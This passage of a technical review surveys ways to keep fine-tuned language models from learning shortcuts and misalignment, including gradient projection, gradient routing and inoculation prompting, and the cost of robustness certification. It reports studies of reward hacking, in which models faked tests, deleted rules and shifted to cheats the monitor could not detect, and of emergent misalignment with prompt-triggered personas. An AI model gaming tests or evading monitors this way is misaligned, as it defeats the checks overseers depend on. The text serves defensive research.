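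The "labelled direction" method also projects gradients, but a judge first labels answers as misaligned or aligned, and the direction is the average difference between the model's representations of the two groups. Misalignment returned in the second pass, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute to the model learning new directions for the persona. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on SAE latents had failed in a similar way. With GRASP, misalignment did not return in three passes.

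GRASP required more training than ordinary fine-tuning. After two passes, its task score was 7.7 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and it needed a third pass to come close. It also required a separate ordinary fine-tuning run to supply the directions. The experiments did not include blocking the second-largest component or a random one, which would have shown how much the choice of direction matters.

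A model with a misalignment score of 0.0% on standard questions may still be misaligned in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP with prompts like these.

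On bad medical advice, GRASP lowered the strict misalignment rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model's style score, which measures how closely its answers to medical questions follow the style of the training data, was 2.28 out of 5, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Hiding the directions from the model during training gave a higher style score, 2.85, but left 1.3% of the answers misaligned. Removing the directions only when the model was used cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

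For the political test, the researchers trained the same small model on 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. They scored its statements on topics such as immigration and gun control from 0 for left-leaning to 1 for right-leaning. The average score rose from 0.336 before training to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, a drift of 0.137. With GRASP, the drift was 0.061.

The GRASP model also gave better financial advice than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77. Both scored below the original model's 1.69, so this experiment shows that GRASP can limit the damage from fine-tuning, not that it preserves a useful skill.

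### Removing the smallest components instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tune all of a model's weights as usual, then decompose each update and delete its smallest components without further training. For the matrix in the example above, their method would keep the component with strength 5, which GRASP blocks, and delete the one with strength 1.

The tests covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification tasks. In CivilComments, the shortcut was the mention of an identity group; in natural language inference, question matching and fact checking, it was word overlap. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the components reduced the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked less well on CivilComments.

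Sun and Troitskii call their method label-free, but they chose how many components to keep by measuring the gap on a validation set with known groups. A developer without group labels would not know how many to keep. Deleting components also moves the model back towards its original weights, which may account for part of the improvement. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge this, but did not compare their method with scaling down the whole update.

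They also tested a case in which the shortcut should not be confined to the small components. They put a fixed marker at the start of every negative film review in the training data, and the fine-tuned model was 51% accurate on balanced test data. The shortcut disappeared only when they removed nearly all of the fine-tuning. Keeping only 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87%, almost the same as the original model's 88%. In the smallest model, keeping 20% had reduced the gap by only about 24%.

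### Do the two papers disagree?

The two groups' results are compatible, but their general explanations conflict. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect a shortcut to be large because the model predicts it poorly. Sun and Troitskii suggest that shortcuts are weaker and less consistent than the task, so they end up among the small components.

Differences in how consistent the shortcuts are could explain both results. In the insecure code data, every example has the malicious persona, so the examples all push the model in the same direction. In CivilComments, many comments that mention an identity group are harmless, so some of the pushes cancel out. A push of +1 from each of 100 examples adds up to 100, whereas +1 from 60 examples and −1 from the other 40 add up to only 20. The film-review marker, which was perfectly consistent, behaved more like the persona than like the shortcuts in the other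 classification tasks.

The type of fine-tuning matters too. GRASP uses LoRA, while Sun and Troitskii changed all the weights. When they trained LoRA updates of rank 16 to 256 on CivilComments, they did not get the same reduction in the gap at full accuracy. They attribute this to the limited rank forcing the task and the shortcut to share a few directions.

Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unknown whether GRASP would block the model from learning the task itself on CivilComments. The size of a component reflects how strong and consistent the training signal for a feature was, not whether the model should have learned that feature.

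### Choosing where the model learns

*Gradient routing* avoids having to find the shortcut in a finished update. The developer decides in advance which part of the network may learn from which examples, then deletes the part that learned the unwanted behaviour. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In a simple version, the parameters consist of a part to keep, θₖ, and a part to delete, θ_d. Each example x has a mask m, which is 1 if someone has flagged the example and 0 otherwise. The updates are

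θₖ ← θₖ − η (1 − m) · ∂ℓ/∂θₖ
θ_d ← θ_d − η · ∂ℓ/∂θ_d

where ℓ is the loss and η the learning rate. Both parts help to make the predictions, but flagged examples change only θ_d.

Routing is more complex than deleting the flagged examples from the dataset, but it can also reduce what the model learns from examples that the developer failed to flag. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. Suppose θ_d has learned a shortcut from the flagged examples and already gives the target answer to an unflagged example a probability of 0.9. The gradient is roughly proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it is about a ninth as large as it would be if the probability were 0.1. The part of the model to be kept is therefore trained less strongly to use the shortcut.

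Cloud and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed only the word "California" to one dimension of its representations. That dimension also came to represent "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". In another test, they tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed more of this knowledge than deleting the labelled stories, but it also worsened the model's performance on other stories.

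Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Compared with filtering out the biology articles, it gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, though general learning took 6% more computation. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 13 million when a standard method was used to make a trained model forget it.

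*Memorization Sinks* (2025) had less success using a similar method to confine memorised text to certain neurons. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before the neurons were removed, and removing them caused more damage the longer the model had trained.

### Routing with an unreliable detector

Newer work applies routing to already pretrained models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAFT, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flags attempts to cheat, and these attempts train only the neurons that will later be deleted.

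One small experiment shows why the researchers do not simply penalise the flagged attempts. A model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave extra points for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor could detect all of them except "indeed". When the researchers penalised what the monitor detected, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

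The same thing happened in a harder task with Qwen3-8B. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value and return the code that tested its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only fake tests. When training penalized these, the model stopped writing them but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts.

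With GRAFT, the model wrote fake tests in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the designated neurons, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Without routing, deleting the same neurons left a cheating rate of about 22%. Part of the explanation is that the detectable cheat still earned a full reward, so training did not push the model to discover the undetectable ones.

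Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to programming tasks, about half of which cheated. Only a fifth of the cheating solutions had labels. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the original model did so about 30% of the time and the fine-tuned model never did. Without such a prompt, most methods had low cheating rates and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one training run.

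Routing can also delete useful skills, because unflagged examples train both sets of neurons and part of what the model learns about the task may be lost with the deleted set. The method also needs examples that differ in whether they show the unwanted behaviour. If a detector flagged every example of insecure code for its malicious persona, the neurons to be kept would learn nothing from that dataset. GRASP, by contrast, works best when the shortcut is present throughout the dataset.

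### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model is used. The method does not directly change the gradients or the weights. Two groups published the idea under the same main title in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model usually answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. Using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code similarly reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write such code.

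Their explanation resembles the third assumption behind GRASP, that surprising features produce large gradients. If an instruction already makes a Spanish answer probable, the gradient is small, so training pushes the model less toward speaking Spanish in general. In support of this, an instruction that looked similar but did not mention the insecure code failed to prevent misalignment.

The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested a shortcut in the ordinary sense. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed the correlation. Telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named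 the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the developer has to know what the shortcut is.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. This strength correlated with how well the instruction worked, at 0.90 on the reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In a test of agreement with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

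### Behaviour that stays available

Inoculation often makes a behaviour depend on the prompt instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one asking it to be "maximally truth-seeking", though these prompts had no such effect on the original model.

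In another of their experiments, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in the format of those examples. They inoculated models by training them with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so in nearly all replies when given the training instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

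Such triggers are hard to predict from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a behaviour was most likely to return under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity between the texts did. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the range of triggers by adding a few clean examples, which show the desired behaviour under prompts that do not ask for the unwanted one.

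In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction used in inoculation prompting with a LoRA update trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach this update and keep it frozen while a second LoRA update learns the task, then discard the first. This also works for behaviours that an instruction cannot produce, such as writing in a cipher that the model does not yet know. Across nine tests, variants of the method had the best average trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, ahead of inoculation prompting and concept ablation fine-tuning, but the results were too uncertain to establish how much better they were. The simplest variant also left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did. It suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but kept less of the wanted one.

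## Can robustness training be afforded in large language models?

Developers probably have enough compute to use a gradient penalty, or a search for damaging changes to embeddings, when they fine-tune a model with billions of parameters. Each multiplies the compute needed for training by a fairly small factor. Searching over whole words takes far more compute, and guaranteed bounds on a model's output are not yet feasible at this scale, since researchers have computed them only for far smaller text models. It is unclear whether a model whose output is stable under small changes to its embeddings relies any less on a shortcut based on meaning.

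### Differentiating twice

An ordinary training step differentiates the loss once, with respect to the model's parameters. A gradient penalty already contains a gradient with respect to the input, so minimizing the penalty requires differentiating that gradient again, with respect to the parameters.

In a transformer, the difficulty is the memory that attention needs. Each attention head compares every token with every other, which produces an N × N table for a text of N tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries. With 12 heads and four texts in a batch, the tables take up 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and differentiating twice requires several sets of them. Ordinary training avoids storing the tables by using FlashAttention, which computes them in small blocks and recomputes them when necessary. Its memory use grows with the length of the text instead of the square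 of the length, which reduces memory use by a factor of 10 to 20, according to *FlashAttention-2* (2023).

FlashAttention does not support the second differentiation. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *FlashBoB* that none of the fast attention options built into PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, support it either. With the standard software, exact second derivatives require the slow version of attention, which stores the tables. With that version, one attention layer of GPT-2 Small ran out of memory in their tests at 8,192 tokens on an 80-gigabyte processor. Their program, FlashBoB, works in blocks and handled 262,144 tokens on the same kind of processor.

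They also measured complete training steps with second derivatives, using one text at a time.

| Model and text length | PyTorch: time, memory | FlashBoB: time, memory |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, 8,192 tokens | 1.21 s, 249 GiB | 0.32 s, 28 GiB |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4,096 tokens | 0.65 s, 153 GiB | 0.25 s, 40 GiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4,096 tokens | 0.57 s, 129 GiB | 0.37 s, 60 GiB |

These steps estimated the curvature of the loss for an optimiser. A gradient penalty on embeddings has a different purpose but needs the same operation inside each attention layer, so it should require a similar amount of compute.

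A gradient penalty needs second derivatives at every step, whereas the optimiser needs them only occasionally. Givans and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, which took 0.63 hours with second derivatives at every tenth step, 0.79 hours at every fifth and 1.24 hours at every second. These times fit a straight line:

hours = 0.47 + 1.55 × (share of steps with second derivatives)

Extending the line to every step gives a training time of about 2.0 hours, roughly four times as long as training without second derivatives. This is a rough estimate for a small model, but a fourfold increase is practical for most fine-tuning.

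Memory is also less of a problem for short texts. At 256 tokens, the slow attention layer took 1.8 milliseconds and FlashBoB took 0.9. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so Ghitu and colleagues could apply gradient penalties to film reviews without special software. Long documents and the written reasoning of recent models would be much harder to handle.

The second differentiation can also be avoided by comparing two ordinary gradients. Let g be the masked gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the embeddings e, let θ be the model's parameters, and let h be a small number. Then

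∇θ(½‖g‖²) ≈ [∇θℓ(e + hg) − ∇θℓ(e)] / h

The left-hand side is the direction that training needs in order to shrink the penalty. The right-hand side contains only first derivatives, taken at the original embeddings and at slightly shifted ones, so FlashAttention works and training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. The drawback is rounding error, because subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses precision, particularly with the 16-bit numbers that large models use.

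### Searching over words

Adv-R4, the word search from Ghitu and colleagues' text experiments, computes a gradient for every candidate word at every spurious position. With 10 positions and 100 candidates, it needs 1,000 backward passes per example. If each of the 25,000 training reviews in Decoy IMDB had 10 spurious words, one epoch would require 25 million backward passes.

The search needs only first derivatives, so it can use fast attention, and the second differentiation is needed only once, for the words the search selects. Each candidate's gradient takes about two-thirds as much computation as an ordinary training step because the search does not need the gradients of the model's parameters. With 1,000 candidates, training still takes more than 600 times as much computation, although processing many candidates in parallel saves time.

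For a semantic shortcut, the lists would be longer. If 1,000 words conveyed something about gender and a long biography contained 50 of them, the search would take 50,000 backward passes for that one text. Rand-R4 takes much less compute because the amount depends only on the number of random samples.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval bound propagation ignores how the numbers in a network vary together, so its ranges usually grow from layer to layer. A unit that adds three inputs, each with a range of width 0.01, produces a range of width 0.03. If each of twelve layers tripled the width, a range of width 0.01 would grow to 0.01 × 3¹², or about 5,314.

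The factor of three is only an illustration. The real factor depends on the weights, and training on the bounds encourages weights that keep the ranges narrow. But the ranges still grow with depth in practice. Heo and colleagues advised using their interval method only for networks of fewer than four layers, and Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report that beyond about ten layers such bounds typically cannot certify anything useful. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers, each with several operations that widen the ranges.

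Attention widens these ranges in two further ways. First, it multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. To compare two tokens, a head multiplies each number in one token's list by the matching number in the other's, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length. Suppose each list has 64 numbers, all known to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the final score between 6.48 and 9.68.

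Second, the *softmax* function turns these scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there are two tokens and both scores lie in the range above, the first token's weight could be anything from 4% to 96%. After one attention layer, the bounds hardly restrict which token the model attends to, even though each original number was known to within about 10%.

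Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show that improving the softmax calculation can't solve this. They derived a fast method for finding the exact minimum of a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own range, and proved that no bound based only on those ranges can be tighter. In a test on artificial data, the method certified 18.0% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. At 32 tokens, the strongest attacks they tried still left the correct answer ahead on average, so loose bounds probably caused at least some of the failures to certify. Tighter bounds would require tracking how the scores vary together, which takes more computation.

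The method raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% for small image classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image divided into 16 patches. With all ten digits, it raised the share only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Normalisation adds another division, since transformers usually rescale each token's vector by dividing it by its standard deviation. If the bounds allow a standard deviation anywhere between 0.1 and 1, the division multiplies the vector by an unknown factor between 1 and 10. Researchers sometimes simplify the model to avoid this. For example, the standard transformers in Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, leave out the division.

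Cert-R4 would have all these problems and also needs bounds on the gradient. It computes them with a method from Wicker and colleagues, the basic version of which assumes that every layer computes a weighted sum with weights that don't depend on the input, followed by an activation function that never decreases. Attention breaks the first assumption, and GELU, the activation function in BERT, breaks the second because it dips slightly for negative inputs.

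### What researchers have certified for text

Most certified results for text deal with synonym substitution. If each of ten words has eight permitted synonyms, there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the text. That is too many to test one by one, so certification uses bounds that cover all of them at once. Casadio and colleagues list model sizes in earlier work by order of magnitude.

| Method | Largest models | Parameters |
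|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds for changed words | small recurrent, convolutional and attention networks | 100,000 |
| Tighter bounds for changed embeddings | small transformers | 1 million |
| Randomised smoothing | BERT, Alpaca | 100 million to billions |

The newest transformer results are still for small models. Liu and colleagues tested models with one to six layers, along with TinyBERT, a four-layer model with about 14.5 million parameters. In each test, they looked for the largest distance that one word's embedding could move with the predicted sentiment guaranteed not to change.

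Their improvement concerns the products inside attention. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y are both valid upper bounds. An earlier method always used the same one of the two. Liu and colleagues use a mixture,

xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy, with α between 0 and 1

and search for the values of α that give the best final result. This certified distances up to 3.6 times as large in the six-layer models, but it took an average of 16 minutes per test on one dataset, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method. A rule that simply picks α = 0 or α = 1 took 13 seconds.

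Training would have to compute such bounds for every example. One pass through 25,000 texts would take almost four days at 13 seconds per text, or nine months at 16 minutes per text. These are overestimates, since each test searched for the largest certifiable distance, while training could use a fixed one. But a model with 7 billion parameters is almost 500 times as large as TinyBERT and typically has around 32 layers, and a biography has many words that convey gender rather than one.

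Other recent work trains small networks to have small derivatives. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds how fast each output can change with each input, and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a bound on the second derivatives. Their guarantee is

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where F is an output, δ is the change in the input, and M and T are the largest possible first and second derivatives. As in the published bound for R4, the second term is unnecessary, because M already limits the slope everywhere. Penalising T may still make the network smoother, but it can't tighten the guarantee.

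The table gives percent accuracy for a recurrent network, both on ordinary text and under an automated attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Training method | Film reviews, ordinary → attacked | Question topics, ordinary → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.1 → 0.2 | 74.7 → 12.2 |
| Interval bounds | 77.6 → 67.5 | 54.3 → 47.3 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 84.3 → 74.2 | 70.7 → 61.7 |
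| First-derivative bounds | 89.6 → 76.8 | 73.0 → 67.0 |
| First- and second-derivative bounds | 88.4 → 86.1 | 66.4 → 88.0 |

Bouri and colleagues describe the results as certified accuracy, but the figures measure resistance to particular attacks, which is weaker evidence. The new method's 88.0% counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it can exceed the model's 66.4% accuracy on ordinary text. As a share of all texts, it is about 58%. The other methods' figures might already be shares of all texts, because none exceeds the accuracy on ordinary text. If so, the new method did worse on question topics than the first-derivative bounds, which reached 67.0%.

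*Randomised smoothing* scales to large models because it treats the model as a black box. It creates many randomly altered copies of a text, has the model classify each one, and takes the most common answer. A simple version hides each word with a probability of 90%. If someone changes one word, the change is visible in only 10% of the copies, so no answer's share of the vote can change by more than 10 percentage points. With two possible answers, one with 65% of the vote still has at least 55% after the change. Changing two words could affect 19% of the copies and reduce 65% to 46%, so the guarantee covers only one changed word.

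The method estimates the vote from a sample, so there is a small chance that its guarantee is wrong. The studies that Casadio and colleagues list used between 5,000 and 30,050 copies per text. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's ordinary answer, so someone who wants the protection has to run the model repeatedly each time they use it. Ghitu and colleagues name randomised smoothing and tighter bounds as possible next steps for R4.

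### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to the input but does not guarantee robustness. Heo and colleagues expected their version, PGD-Ex, to scale without problems. For text, it would change the embeddings of the masked tokens instead of pixels.

This is closely related to the gradient penalty. In the formula that compares two ordinary gradients, setting the penalty's weight equal to h cancels the gradient at the original embeddings and leaves only ∇θℓ(e + hg). Training with that penalty weight is therefore approximately the same as training on embeddings moved one step in the damaging direction.

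The search needs no second derivatives, list of words or special attention software. With the seven steps that Heo and colleagues used on images, the arithmetic suggests that training would take six or seven times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with the factor of 4.9 that they measured. Using fewer steps reduces the computation but makes the search more likely to miss the worst change. The search also becomes less reliable as the number of masked dimensions grows. With 200 masked tokens of 4,096 numbers each, it has more than 800,000 numbers to adjust.

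Shifting the model's internal representations can take less compute than shifting its embeddings. If the shift comes after layer 16 of a 32-layer model, each search step reruns only the upper half. Researchers have used both kinds of training on chat models with billions of parameters, mostly to make them refuse harmful requests more reliably.

Training for this kind of robustness often reduces accuracy on ordinary text. The adversarial method in the table, which searches the region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms, reduced it by 4 to 5 percentage points, and interval bounds reduced it by 11 to 20. These results are from small recurrent networks that had to resist changes to any word. A mask would limit the changes to irrelevant words, so the loss might be smaller.

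### Does a small ball contain a change of meaning?

These methods usually require the model's predictions to stay stable within a small ball around each embedding. Hardly any points in such a ball correspond to a sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests.

Casadio and colleagues studied the gap using medical queries and questions that ask whether the user is talking to a robot. They used existing language models to turn each sentence into a single vector, then trained and verified a small classifier on those vectors. Smaller balls around the vectors were easier to verify but captured fewer new sentences of the same class. The researchers then had software reword each sentence and drew a box around the vectors of the original and its rewordings. These boxes were easier to verify than balls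 and captured more new sentences, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier on damaging points from the boxes generally worked better than training it on those from balls.

A verified region can also contain sentences that need a different answer. A language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question "are you one?". If the vector of the second sentence lies in a verified region around the first, the proof guarantees that both sentences get the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Even replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

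Casadio and colleagues tested rewordings meant to preserve the meaning. They did not test changes to a spurious meaning, so any conclusion here about semantic shortcuts is an inference from geometry.

Suppose the embeddings of "she" and "he" are 4 units apart, and training makes the model stable within a ball of radius 0.5 around each. The balls do not touch, so the model can give one answer throughout the first and another throughout the second. It would pass every robustness test and still rely completely on gender. A ball around "she" large enough to include "he" would also include every other word within 4 units. Embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so a model stable across a large ball might lose distinctions it needs.

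Small balls therefore provide little evidence about a semantic shortcut. A region built from a counterfactual edit would be more relevant. If x₀ represents a biography of a man and x₁ represents the same biography rewritten about a woman, training could require stable predictions along the line between them:

x(t) = x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀), with t between 0 and 1

Moving along the line between the two versions changes the gender and, if the edit is good, little else. Checking five points on the line takes five runs of the layers above the representation, far fewer than the word search needs. The check also requires one vector per text, or some way to match the tokens of the two versions when their lengths differ. Points in the middle of the line may not correspond to any text, so stability there matters less than agreement between the two ends.

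Rewordings might help more directly with shortcuts based on style. Formal and casual versions of a review express the same opinion in different styles, so a model that gives the same answer for all of them cannot be basing that answer on formality. But if every version describes a woman, the model can rely on her gender as much as before.
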